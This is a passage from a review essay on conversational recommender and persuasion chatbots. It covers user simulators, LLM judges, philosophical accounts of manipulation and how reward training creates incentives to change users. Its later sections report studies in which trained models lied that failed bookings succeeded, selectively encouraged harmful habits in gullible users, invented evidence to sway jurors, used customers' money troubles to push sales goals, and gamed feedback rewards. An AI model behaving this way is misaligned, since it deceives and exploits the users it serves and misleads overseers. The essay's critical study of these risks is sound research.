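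These were mostly older recommenders, and a stronger language model might imitate users better. Google researchers Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested this with more recent models in *ConvApparel*. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants looked for clothes with a chatbot, then built three simulators from Gemini models: one with only a prompt, one that also saw similar human conversations, and one fine-tuned on the human data. A trained classifier could tell simulated conversations from human ones with 99% accuracy, and even a simple program using only single words and word pairs reached 92%.

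Meshi and colleagues also tested whether the simulators reacted like people, since a simulator can sound different from people and still be useful. About a fifth of the human conversations were with a deliberately bad recommender, which misread requests and digressed into trivia. Simulators given only conversations with the good recommender still showed more frustration with the bad one and accepted its recommendations less often, as people did. The simulator that relied only on a prompt, which is the kind most planner studies use, adapted less realistically.

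### Language models as judges

Many tests also use a language model to judge whether the conversation succeeded. Researchers usually justify this by showing that the model agrees with human annotators, but those annotators didn't take part in the conversation either. The ConvApparel participants rated their own satisfaction and frustration for each turn, right after each task, so Meshi and colleagues could compare the model's and annotators' judgments with the participants' own ratings.

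| Kendall's $\tau$ | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Language model and the user | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| Human onlooker and the user | 0.155 | 0.120 |
| Language model and human onlooker | 0.579 | 0.485 |

The model's judgments matched the onlookers' fairly well, but neither revealed much about how the user felt. The model also exaggerated the difference between the good and bad recommenders. Judges are more reliable on visible events, such as whether the user accepted an item, where the model and the onlookers agreed about 81% of the time.

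Another problem arises when one model fills several roles. In iEvaLM, the same OpenAI model played the user and scored how persuasive the recommender's explanations were, and PEPPER's simulator and judge also share a model. If a model tends to favor some style of argument, the simulated user may accept it and the judge may rate it highly. In the charity experiments, ChatGPT compared its own replies with those of human persuaders, so a preference for its own style could have inflated the 91% score it gave GDP-Zero. This bias would matter less when it compared planned with unplanned replies, since ChatGPT wrote both.

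### Training against users who resist

One remedy for simulated users that give in too easily is to train them to resist. In *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (October 2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues presented MASP, which trains a chatbot and a simulated user against each other. They tested it on charity appeals, emotional support, empathetic conversation and haggling, but not on product recommendation.

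MASP describes the user's state of mind in words (what she believes, wants and intends) and with three numbers for her receptivity, confidence and mood. It converts the description into a vector $z_t$. A fixed target vector $z^*$ describes the outcome the chatbot is after, such as a user who trusts the charity and intends to donate now. Leaving out some weights, her progress is

$$s_t = \frac{(z_t - z_0)\cdot(z^* - z_0)}{\lVert z^* - z_0\rVert^2}$$

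This is 0 in her starting state $z_0$ and 1 at the target. The chatbot never sees $z_t$. It works from an estimate, $\hat z_t$, that a separate network makes from the conversation. The rewards for the chatbot ($S$) and the user ($U$) are

$$r_t^S = w_1\,\Delta s_t - w_2\lVert \hat z_t - z_t\rVert^2 \qquad r_t^U = -w_1\,\Delta s_t + w_3\,q_t$$

Here $\Delta s_t$ is the change in progress during the turn, and $q_t$ is 1 if a language-model judge finds the user's reply rational and −1 if not. In the charity task, $w_1$ is 1 and $w_3$ is 0.5. A user who moves 0.2 toward donating for a good reason earns −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. A user who refuses and doesn't move earns 0.5 if the refusal has a good reason and −0.5 if it has none. The best strategy is therefore to resist whenever there is a good reason to, but not to refuse everything. Training alternates between the two sides, updating one while the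 other stays fixed.

Liu and colleagues also introduced a stricter success rate, which counts a donation only if the judge found the user's replies consistently rational up to that point. The table shows results for 99 charity conversations, using a 4-billion-parameter model. "Compliant" users imitate the people in the original data, and "resistant" users come from MASP's training.

| | Compliant: success | Compliant: rational success | Resistant: success | Resistant: rational success |
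|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 61.6% | 38.4% | 57.6% | 45.5% |
| Planner without self-play | 67.7% | 43.4% | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| MASP | 85.9% | 55.6% | 78.8% | 56.6% |

With compliant users, more than a third of the successes fail the stricter test for every system. For example, 30 of MASP's 85 successes failed. Some of those 30 users may have had a reason to agree, because one irrational reply of any kind disqualifies a success within six turns. Still, the ordinary success rate clearly includes many agreements that a sensible person would not have given.

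The results are weaker evidence that training on compliant users produces brittle planners. The two comparison systems lost only 4 and 6 percentage points against resistant users, and MASP lost 7. Neither comparison system had the same reinforcement learning against a compliant user, which would be the direct test. The charity results do support the claim that practice against resistant users helps with both kinds of user.

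The training also did not always produce resistance. In haggling, where the chatbot was the buyer, the trained seller accepted deals that favoured the buyer more often than the untrained seller did, so Liu and colleagues relabelled the trained seller as the easy opponent. They had set the weight on rationality to zero for every task except charity. MASP successfully closed a deal with the trained seller 69% of the time, but only 7% of the conversations counted as rational successes.

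Scoring planners by average turns can favour a chatbot that asks for money too soon, because shorter conversations score better. One variant of MASP omits the opening phase, in which the chatbot explains the cause and asks for the user's views. This variant reached donations faster than the full version (3.83 turns against 4.08 with compliant users), and its success rate was barely lower. But its rational success rate was 28.3%, compared with 55.6% for the full version.

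The simulator in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records the user's beliefs and intentions, which can change only when the system tries to influence her, not when it asks a question or makes small talk. The researchers checked that stronger arguments moved her further. With this simulator, GPT-5.5 secured donation commitments in 45% of conversations without a planner, and none of the planning methods added to it did better. The researchers' own trained system, built on a much smaller model, reached 46%. UP-NRPA had success rates near 100% on the same task, so a planner's score can depend more on the simulator than on the planner.

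Neither study tested its chatbot on real users. Human annotators agreed with MASP's rationality judge on 92% of replies, but they did not take part in the conversations. Ma and colleagues used the same DeepSeek model for their simulator and their outcome judge, and they call for independent judges and experiments with people.

### What the scores leave out

Researchers rarely ask users about their experience. For their 2025 review, Mahmud and colleagues screened 356 records and found 23 qualifying studies, published over eight years. Their search required the phrase "user experience" or its abbreviation, so it probably missed some relevant studies. Eighteen of the 23 measured satisfaction, mostly with a survey at the end, and few tracked how people felt from one turn to the next.

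Asking users to rate a conversation can reveal problems that the acceptance rate misses. In ConvApparel, the bad recommender lowered average satisfaction from 0.38 to 0.23 and raised frustration from 0.06 to 0.16, and both differences were highly significant. The acceptance rate fell by 10.8%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Some people evidently accept an item after a conversation they disliked.

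Of these tests, ConvApparel comes closest to measuring what users get out of the conversation, because it records how they felt and how likely they were to buy. But the participants answered minutes later, without having worn the clothes. To measure later satisfaction or regret, researchers would have to contact buyers after they had used the product, or count returns.

The standard scores also don't measure whether the system's claims are true. T-EPL's conversation about the male actor who had supposedly won Best Actress ended in an acceptance, so it counts as a success. MASP instructs its judge that a rational user changes her mind when she gets a "concrete and honest reason", but gives it only the conversation and her state of mind, so the judge can't check a claim about the charity against the facts.

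The scores also don't show whether the system withheld a better item. Suppose two phones meet all of a customer's needs, one at $300 and one at $500, and the chatbot mentions only the expensive one. If she accepts it on the first turn, the chatbot gets a perfect score on all three standard measures. To notice the problem, a tester would have to compare the phone she accepted with the rest of the catalogue. PEPPER addresses a small part of this problem by counting how many of a user's liked items the system mentions, so omitting one lowers the system's score. However, it covers only items in the user's record and wouldn't account for the $200 price difference.

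A satisfaction survey could miss manipulation, as a customer may be delighted with her phone only because she never heard of an alternative. In ConvApparel, Meshi and colleagues tested a bad recommender that was confusing and unhelpful, which users notice, but they didn't test one that was pleasant, fluent and dishonest.

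## When does persuasion by a recommender become manipulation?

A tester who wants to catch a pleasant but dishonest recommender has to decide what counts as manipulation, and philosophers disagree about that. Four conversations illustrate the difficulty. A chatbot asks a woman about genres and actors until it finds the film she wants. The bot promoting *Kung Fu Panda 3* chats with the retired man about Jay Chou before recommending it. A bookshop's bot recommends a history book because the publisher has paid for the recommendation. It says truthfully that the book is vivid and well researched and that a rival "covers the same period", but it says nothing else about the rival, which has better reviews. A phone shop's bot tells a customer that a phone is waterproof when it isn't.

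Hardly anyone would object to the search for the film or defend the false claim about the phone. It is harder to say what, if anything, is wrong with the chat about Jay Chou and the praise for the sponsored book.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion has open goals, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead describes manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding. Damaging someone's judgement in full view is therefore manipulation under the first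 definition but not the second.

### Does the influence have to be hidden?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This view is appealing because people can weigh, discount or resist an influence only if they notice it.

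In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk collects cases in which the influence is not hidden. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. Zaire, an expert in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows why they appear and tries to ignore them, but still begins to doubt her plans not to have children.

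Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view makes whether someone is manipulating depend too much on the target. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride by asking what his colleagues will think when they see him in that car. If the buyer sees through this, the view implies that no manipulation took place, even though the salesman did the same thing he would have done with a buyer who didn't.

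In reply to such cases, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. But the definition of coercion they cite requires that the person be left with only one acceptable choice, and Janice could still have gone to New York. Covertness may work better as a warning sign than as a definition of manipulation, which is roughly the position of *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023).

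Another question is what a system must hide for its persuasion to count as manipulation. The retired man knows that the bot is recommending a film, but not that it chose the film before he said a word. Carroll and colleagues note that people can be unaware of how a system decides, how its designers trained it, or even that it is operating, and they leave open which of these matters. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) offers a more useful answer for chatbots. It defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. A shopper doesn't need to understand tree search, but she would probably trust the bot's praise for an item less if she knew that the shop had chosen it in advance.

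### What does it do to a person's reasoning?

Other accounts define manipulation by its effect on a person's thinking. In the simplest version, manipulation bypasses reason altogether, as a subliminal "Drink Coke" message would if it worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in 2026, objects that hardly any ordinary tactic does this. Janice, for example, still thinks about her parents' fear before she decides. But a definition that covered every non-rational influence would be too broad. Graphic warnings about smoking may work on people's feelings without telling them anything new, and they aren't obviously manipulative.

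A more plausible version is that manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse. Massimo Renzo, for example, argues that manipulators use a person's ability to act on reasons to make her respond to those reasons badly. This account fits conversational recommenders, since customers do think about what a chatbot tells them. However, it has to specify which reasons count. The reader of history books might have reason to want the best-reviewed book, the one she would enjoy most, or the one closest to her request, and these could be three different books.

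In 1996, Noggle himself defined manipulation more specifically, as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. A bot that deliberately kept a customer talking about a phone's colour when she needed a long battery life would be manipulating her without saying anything false.

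Nagging is an awkward case for this account. A teenager who asks for a new phone twenty times isn't tricking anyone, and the parent who gives in may have no false beliefs. Noggle argues in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) and his book *Manipulation* (2025) that pressure and trickery both work by getting people to make a mistake. With pressure, the mistake is acting against one's own better judgement. That may describe a worn-out parent, but a parent could also sensibly decide that it's worth buying the phone to end the nagging.

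The 1996 account also judges the attempt by the influencer's own standards, so *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) calls it influencer-centered. On this account, a salesman who sincerely believes that a phone is waterproof isn't manipulating anyone when he says so. Some of Noggle's critics use an objective standard instead, which here would mean asking whether the customer's belief is false. That standard is easier to apply to a chatbot, which may have no view of its own about what customers ought to believe or want.

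On Klenk's alternative view, someone acts manipulatively if he wants another person to do something and chooses a method without caring whether it shows her the reasons she has for doing it. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk later changed his word for this from "carelessness" to "indifference", because many manipulators plan carefully.

Planners trained on acceptance fit this description well. CSI, the sales agent built by Kim and colleagues, picks its type of argument to suit the customer's profile. If it would replace facts with flattery whenever flattery sold more, then even its truthful arguments are manipulative by Klenk's definition. But Klenk separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated, so a customer who buys for good reasons may not have been manipulated, even though the bot wasn't aiming to give good reasons. He also accepts that parents who use whatever method works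 on a small child are manipulating the child, and thinks this is often permissible. So on his account, a manipulative chatbot isn't necessarily doing anything wrong.

### Can a program manipulate anyone?

Many accounts of manipulation require an intention, which a program may not have in the way that people do. Accounts that drop this requirement need another way to rule out cases that don't seem to be manipulation. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes how another person sets off a sudden desire in Daniel to get drunk and relive an old relationship. The influence bypasses his reasoning, but it would be odd to say that this person had manipulated him.

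Carroll and colleagues instead define intention by what a system does. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition does not imply that the system is conscious, and it distinguishes systematic patterns from accidents. Henry Ashton, a co-author, has proposed a stricter test with four conditions: the system has other options, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

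These conditions are usually hard to check because a neural network's predictions are encoded in its weights, but GDP-Zero, the charity planner, makes its predictions explicit. It chooses moves by their simulated effect on the donor's willingness to give, so in Ashton's sense it intends her to become more willing. That doesn't show that it intends to deceive her, which on the usual definition would require it to treat a claim as false and try to make her believe it.

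According to Carroll and colleagues, a system has an incentive to change someone's mind if doing so is one of the ways its actions can raise its reward. By this definition, RTCP, the planner in the Jay Chou example, has no incentive to convince the man, because its reward ignores his replies. Yet Dao and colleagues built it to do just that. The intention belongs to the designers, so someone who looked for it only inside the program would miss it.

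Carroll and colleagues insist that the people who build a system remain responsible for it even if we describe the system as having intent. People choose the target, the reward and the definition of success. Kim and colleagues, for instance, chose to count purchases above budget as wins. Designers can be responsible without having planned any particular trick. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate by aiming to get her way and being reckless about how, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests extending this idea to designers who don't take enough care to prevent manipulation. A company that rewards its bot for every sale and never checks what the bot tells customers seems to fit this description. If the shop chooses the target and a software firm sets the reward, both share the responsibility.

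### The four conversations compared

The table applies three of the accounts to the four conversations. The middle column combines Renzo's and Noggle's views, which give similar answers here.

| | Hidden influence | Damaged reasoning | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to find a wanted film | No | No | No, if the answers decide the film |
| Chat about Jay Chou to sell his film | Yes, if the target is secret | Only if he takes it for impartial advice | Yes, if the bot would use any topic that worked |
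| Faint praise for the sponsored book's rival | Yes, if the payment is secret | Yes, if the rival suits her better | Yes, if the bot praises whatever pays |
| False claim that a phone is waterproof | Yes, unless she spots it | Yes | Yes, if the bot says whatever sells |

The accounts agree about the film and almost agree about the phone. The woman choosing a film can see why the bot is asking about genres, and a different answer would bring her a different film. The customer in the phone shop is reasoning from a false premise. An honest error in the shop's database would mislead her and leave her worse off in the same way, but it wouldn't be deception in the strict sense, which requires intent. If the shop kept rewarding the bot for such sales, however, it could no longer call the error honest.

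The comparison of the two books is also manipulative on most of these accounts. Every sentence in it is true, but the faint praise implies that the rival has little to recommend it. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real plane crashes. The accounts disagree if the sponsored book happens to be the better choice for this reader. She ends up with a true belief about which book to buy, so there is little to object to on an objective version of Noggle's view. On other accounts, it still matters that the bot hid the payment and made its case without regard to whether she had good reasons.

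People with different views of manipulation disagree most about the Jay Chou chat. If Chou is in the film, the man's love of his songs is a real reason to watch it, though perhaps a weak one. He reasons well enough from what he hears, but he doesn't know that the bot would have tried to steer the chat to *Kung Fu Panda 3* whatever he liked. People who think manipulation must damage someone's reasoning can call this ordinary salesmanship, but people who object to hidden aims can't dismiss it that way.

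Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process, which is disrespect for someone's ability to decide, from harm in the outcome, which occurs only if the influence works and leaves the person worse off. Someone manipulated into watching a film may love it, so the process can be harmful even when the outcome is not. Changing the default on organ donor forms can greatly increase registrations because people tend to stay with the default, and many consider that a benefit even though it bypasses people's deliberation. A regulator might reasonably care most about outcomes, but a company testing a chatbot before release has to examine the process because there are no outcomes yet.

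### In defence of persuasion

Enthusiastic recommendations are an ordinary part of selling, and a shopping chatbot that never made them would do its job poorly. The Encyclopedia cites two defenders of advertising. Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that it very seldom manipulates its audience, and Michael Phillips argued in 1997, from a large body of evidence, that critics vastly overestimate its power. Both wrote before companies could advertise through conversations with chatbots, so their conclusions may not apply to them.

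Some philosophers go further and defend a good deal of manipulation. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, calls it pervasive and argues that it isn't typically bad, since people use it all the time to put each other at ease. Sarah Buss points out that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that it is hard to imagine courtship without some manipulation. The usual answer is that free choice isn't worth much without accurate information, as with the phone customer, who freely chose a phone that will break in the rain.

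Users' expectations also matter. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and those terms vary. A customer in a phone shop expects the staff to praise the phones, but someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot for a good history book probably expects impartial advice, so similar sales talk would violate the terms. TopDial's bots, which pose as fellow film lovers, make the problem worse by inviting the trust people give to a friend.

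The best argument for persuasive recommendation is that people often don't know what they want. A bot that refused to influence anyone could hardly have helped the people in the sweater study. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a forum post, argues more generally that human goals are partly unsettled and open to change, which makes it very hard to draw a principled line between good advice and manipulation. Some people even ask for influence, like the person in Carroll and colleagues' example who wants a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics.

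This is a good defence of showing people unfamiliar things and explaining why they might like them, but a weaker defence of a fixed target. Every recommender has to mention something first, just as a cafeteria has to put some dish at eye level. The Encyclopedia argues that the inevitability of some influence doesn't justify every deliberate use of it. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) adds the practical objection that manipulation replaces the choice of the person affected, who usually knows more about her own life, with the choice of an outsider who knows less. A customer with vague preferences may not know much either, but a bot with a fixed target has no reason to find out what would suit her.

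### What disclosure and refusal add

Suppose the bot told the retired man that a cinema had asked it to promote *Kung Fu Panda 3*, and that he might enjoy the film because Jay Chou is in it. He would hear the same reason to watch it, but he could also judge how far to trust the recommendation. If he still went, Carroll and colleagues would call that persuasion. Telling him only that he is talking to a bot, as Wang and colleagues recommend for TopDial, would hide the important fact that the cinema had asked for the promotion.

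Disclosure does less for the reader of the sponsored book. If a label discloses that the publisher has paid, she knows to be careful with the praise, but she doesn't learn that the rival has better reviews. Such a label also doesn't correct a false claim about a phone. Zaire's case shows that people can know exactly why they are seeing an advertisement and still feel its influence. Klenk worries that if we define manipulation as hidden influence, governments will find it easier to educate the public than to restrain manipulators.

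A real chance to refuse helps protect customers from pressure, which disclosure doesn't do. At a minimum, the system should stop pitching an item once the customer says no, and still help her find another. TopDial and RTCP fall short of this because neither is built to stop at a first refusal. But customers also need accurate information to decide whether to refuse, since one who wrongly thinks her phone is waterproof has no reason to say no.

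Carroll and colleagues also suggest asking people afterwards whether they approve of how a system has changed them. A shop could ask the reader a month later whether she was glad she bought the sponsored book. She might well say yes without knowing about the payment or the rival's reviews, so the shop would learn more if it told her about them first.

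## Can training for user acceptance teach a system to manipulate?

A company can train a system to manipulate customers without intending to. If the system is rewarded when customers accept its recommendations, and changing a customer makes her more likely to accept, training can lead the system to change her.

Suppose a film chatbot makes two recommendations to the same woman, a week apart. She likes documentaries and accepts one 60% of the time. The chatbot could instead use the first week to talk up a superhero series. She accepts the first film only 30% of the time, but the pitch makes her so curious about the series that she is certain to accept the next one. If each acceptance earns a reward of 1, the two plans are worth

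$$\text{serve her tastes: } 0.6 + 0.6\gamma \qquad \text{change her tastes: } 0.3 + 1.0\gamma$$

A system that looks only one turn ahead has a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0, so it recommends the documentary. Changing her tastes scores higher when $0.4\gamma$ exceeds 0.3, that is, when $\gamma$ is above 0.75. At 0.95, the plan to change her tastes scores 1.25 and the documentary plan scores 1.17. If the chatbot gets a third week and her new taste lasts, the threshold falls to 0.5, so the incentive to change her tastes grows with the length of the relationship.

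Many dialogue planners stop when the user first accepts a recommendation, which changes these values. Serving her tastes is then worth $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.6\gamma$, because the second recommendation matters only if the first one failed. Changing her tastes is worth $0.3 + 0.7\gamma$, which is higher whenever the discount factor is above about 0.65.

The system can learn this without any concept of taste, because the Bellman equation credits the first pitch with whatever rewards tend to follow it. The reward also doesn't measure whether the woman is better off. It is the same whether she is glad to have discovered superhero films, as people often are when a friend introduces them to something new, or has lost interest in documentaries that she would have enjoyed more.

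### A news recommender that polarised its readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested this incentive on simulated news readers. They define "user tampering" as a recommender changing a user's opinions or preferences to earn more reward later. The incentive exists whenever recommendations affect the user's tastes, those tastes affect her later clicks, and the clicks affect the reward.

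Their recommender showed each reader 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each reader had a hidden probability of clicking on each source. A "strong left" reader, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. The recommender's only inputs were how many articles it had shown from each source and how many the reader had clicked. It received a reward of 1 per click, with a discount factor of 0.999, the same as SAPIENT's.

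Kasirzadeh and Evans also programmed a way to influence the readers. Whenever a left-wing reader saw a right-wing article, her chance of clicking on left-wing articles tended to rise, up to a limit of 75%. Right-wing readers reacted the same way to left-wing articles. They based this rule loosely on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more partisan.

A rough calculation shows why the rule matters. If the strong-left reader's tastes stayed the same, thirty left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks. If ten right-wing articles were enough to push her tastes to their limit, those ten would get one click and the next twenty left-wing articles would get 15, or 16 in total.

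The recommender learned by Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state. It trained on five types of reader, and the researchers then ran 10,000 test sessions with each type. For roughly the first quarter of a session, it showed left-wing readers centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed them mostly left-wing articles, which they now wanted more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. With centrists, whom the programmed rule didn't affect, it recommended what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with types of reader not included in its training.

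Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude rule that recommends articles at random ten times and then sticks with the source that has earned the most clicks per article. It earned a similar reward, and they conclude that a recommender can do well without tampering. But about a third of those random articles would come from the opposing side, so the rule also polarised its readers, though accidentally. A fairer comparison would have used a recommender that never showed a partisan reader articles from the other side.

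The experiment shows that a standard learning method will find and use a way to change people if one exists. It can't show that one exists, because the researchers programmed the polarising effect into the simulated readers.

Under their formal definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different choice from the one it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on tastes. A developer with a simulator could test other systems for this by training the same planner twice, once with users whose tastes can change and once with users whose tastes are fixed, and comparing the choices the two versions make.

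### Learning to target two users in a hundred

The news recommender needed about half of each session to prepare the reader. However, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a language model can learn to manipulate in conversations of only one or two turns.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. It talked to simulated users, and another language model, playing the user, rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth, and repeated the process. They built four settings:

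| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chat | Support for a harmful habit the user wanted to continue | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistant | Not hearing that a booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience soon after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks |
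| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The booking assistant is the closest to a shopping chatbot. Its booking tool always failed, and users couldn't see the error. Users gave low ratings when the assistant admitted the failure, so it learned to say the booking had gone through. Sometimes it raised doubts about the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. A real traveller would discover the lie, but only after giving the rating.

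In the first round of experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hard truths, so Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and their profiles suggested gullibility or too much dependence on the chatbot. The others rewarded good advice, and their profiles suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving nearly everyone else good advice.

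A model gets the highest reward only if it tells gameable users apart from the rest. Encouraging every user would lose reward with the 98% who aren't gameable, and encouraging nobody would miss some with the 2% who are. A model that makes this distinction is hard to catch because average satisfaction barely changes, and a tester who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no gameable user.

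A model can learn to target gameable users even when their profiles don't mention gullibility. In one version of the experiment, with equal numbers of both groups, gameable users differed from the others only in liking red instead of blue, and the model learned to use that difference. In another, the two groups started with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from their replies. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. A conversational recommender is good at this kind of inference because it is designed to work out what sort of person it is talking to.

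The safeguards helped only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to stop the harmful behaviour, yet it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Filtering out harmful conversations with a second model before training worked better in some settings, but in the booking task it mostly replaced the open lie with subtler attempts to discourage the user from booking, which the filter often missed.

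Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" rather than tampering, because the model exploited mistakes that users were already prone to make when they rated it and didn't need to change what they wanted. In the two-turn example, a low discount factor would remove the incentive to develop new tastes in users but not the incentive to lie, since a lie can be rewarded on the same turn.

### What later experiments found

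Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, ran a similar experiment with an AI therapist and got a weaker result. They trained a model on the conversations that simulated users rated highest, varied the share of users who rewarded bad advice, and then tested the model's honesty on unrelated tasks. The model was deceptive in 27.9% of test cases when no users rewarded bad advice, 30.5% when a tenth did, 28.8% when a fifth did, and 36.5% when all did. The rate rose overall but unevenly, and the increase at a tenth was small. The test didn't measure whether the model misled the users who rewarded bad advice, so it can't confirm or contradict the targeting result.

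In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Twenty simulated customers compared pairs of pitches, and each model trained on the ones that most of them preferred. The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. These figures come from different training methods, and the 14% is a relative increase from a small base. Under the method that produced it, the share of the Llama model's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand. With the same method, the model's share of wins against its untrained version was 5.9 percentage points above an even split.

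In one example, the untrained model didn't mention what a watch case was made of, while a trained version said it was silicone, which wasn't in the product description. People also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Since very few pitches contained misrepresentations, most of that advantage must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. The experiment therefore shows that training for sales can slightly increase falsehoods, but it doesn't show that they caused the sales.

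The effect was much larger when the reward depended directly on changing someone's mind. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The model had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a simulated juror. After each turn, the juror gave a probability of convicting. The main part of the reward was

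$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's probability before the first message and $\mu_3$ is the probability after the third. Because the evidence was fixed, the researchers could check, with the help of another language model, whether the prosecutor had made something up.

With a sceptical juror who started at 10%, training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average shift from 0.37 to 0.86. It also raised the number of invented claims from about one per trial to more than six, although nobody had told the model to invent evidence. Misrepresentation, pressure and false information were among the tactics most closely associated with a large shift, but so were some honest ones, such as logical argument. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so training strengthened both kinds when they shifted the juror.

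The model also invented more claims in tasks outside the courtroom. In one, a sales conversation, an agent tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, using five features whose true values the researchers knew. The 8-billion-parameter model had never trained on house sales, but after the courtroom training it invented more than twice as many claims as before.

Some of these inventions may not be deception in the strict sense, because the models became worse at recognising invented evidence as false as training went on, even when Wei and colleagues asked them about it outside the trial. A customer who is told that a damp house is dry is misled whether or not the seller knows the truth, so a developer can't rule out the problem by checking whether the model recognises its claims as false.

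The sceptical juror also drew more false claims than the neutral one. By the end of training, the smaller model used false information in 73% of trials with the neutral juror and nearly all trials with the sceptical one. This complicates the case for training planners against resistant users, as MASP did to make its charity chatbot more robust. Resistance should push a planner toward better arguments only if the simulated user, or a judge, can detect false claims.

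The best evidence from real users comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the company's chatbot partly to earn "Love" reactions, using a model that predicts which replies will get one. They kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from live traffic. The version trained with the most weight on Love reactions received 28% more of them, although they remained rare, at roughly 1.3 per thousand messages. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

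This chatbot also learned to game its reward, but fairly harmlessly. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so it began to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. "Bye" appeared in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which would be a serious fault in a recommender, since it has to find out what people want. Han and colleagues didn't report deception or the targeting of vulnerable users, but they looked mainly at tone and obvious gaming, so they could have missed subtler problems.

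A system can manipulate users without being trained to win their acceptance. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 existing models a one-sentence sales goal that customers couldn't see. One simulated airline customer said money was extremely tight and asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund every time when it had no sales goal, but when given the goal, it cited her tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

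Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the goal, and 12 used a customer's distress or lack of money to do so. Among the nine open models, customers who mentioned money trouble faced this pressure more often than those who said money was no issue, and the sales goal widened the gap by 10.4 percentage points. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. So a newer model can resist such an instruction, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether it would still resist after training on sales.

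### Which planners could learn to change a user

Whether a dialogue planner can learn to manipulate users depends on the simulated users it trains with. SAPIENT's simulated diners have fixed tastes that its recommendations cannot change, so training does not reward it for changing them. The reward itself does not rule out manipulation. If a company retrained SAPIENT on conversations with real diners, whose tastes can change, the same reward could favour changing them.

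A planner's situation is different if its simulated user can be persuaded and its value estimate is the probability that the user complies.

| Planner | Can the simulated user be talked round? | What the planner tries to increase | Can it gain by influencing her? |
|---|---|---|---|
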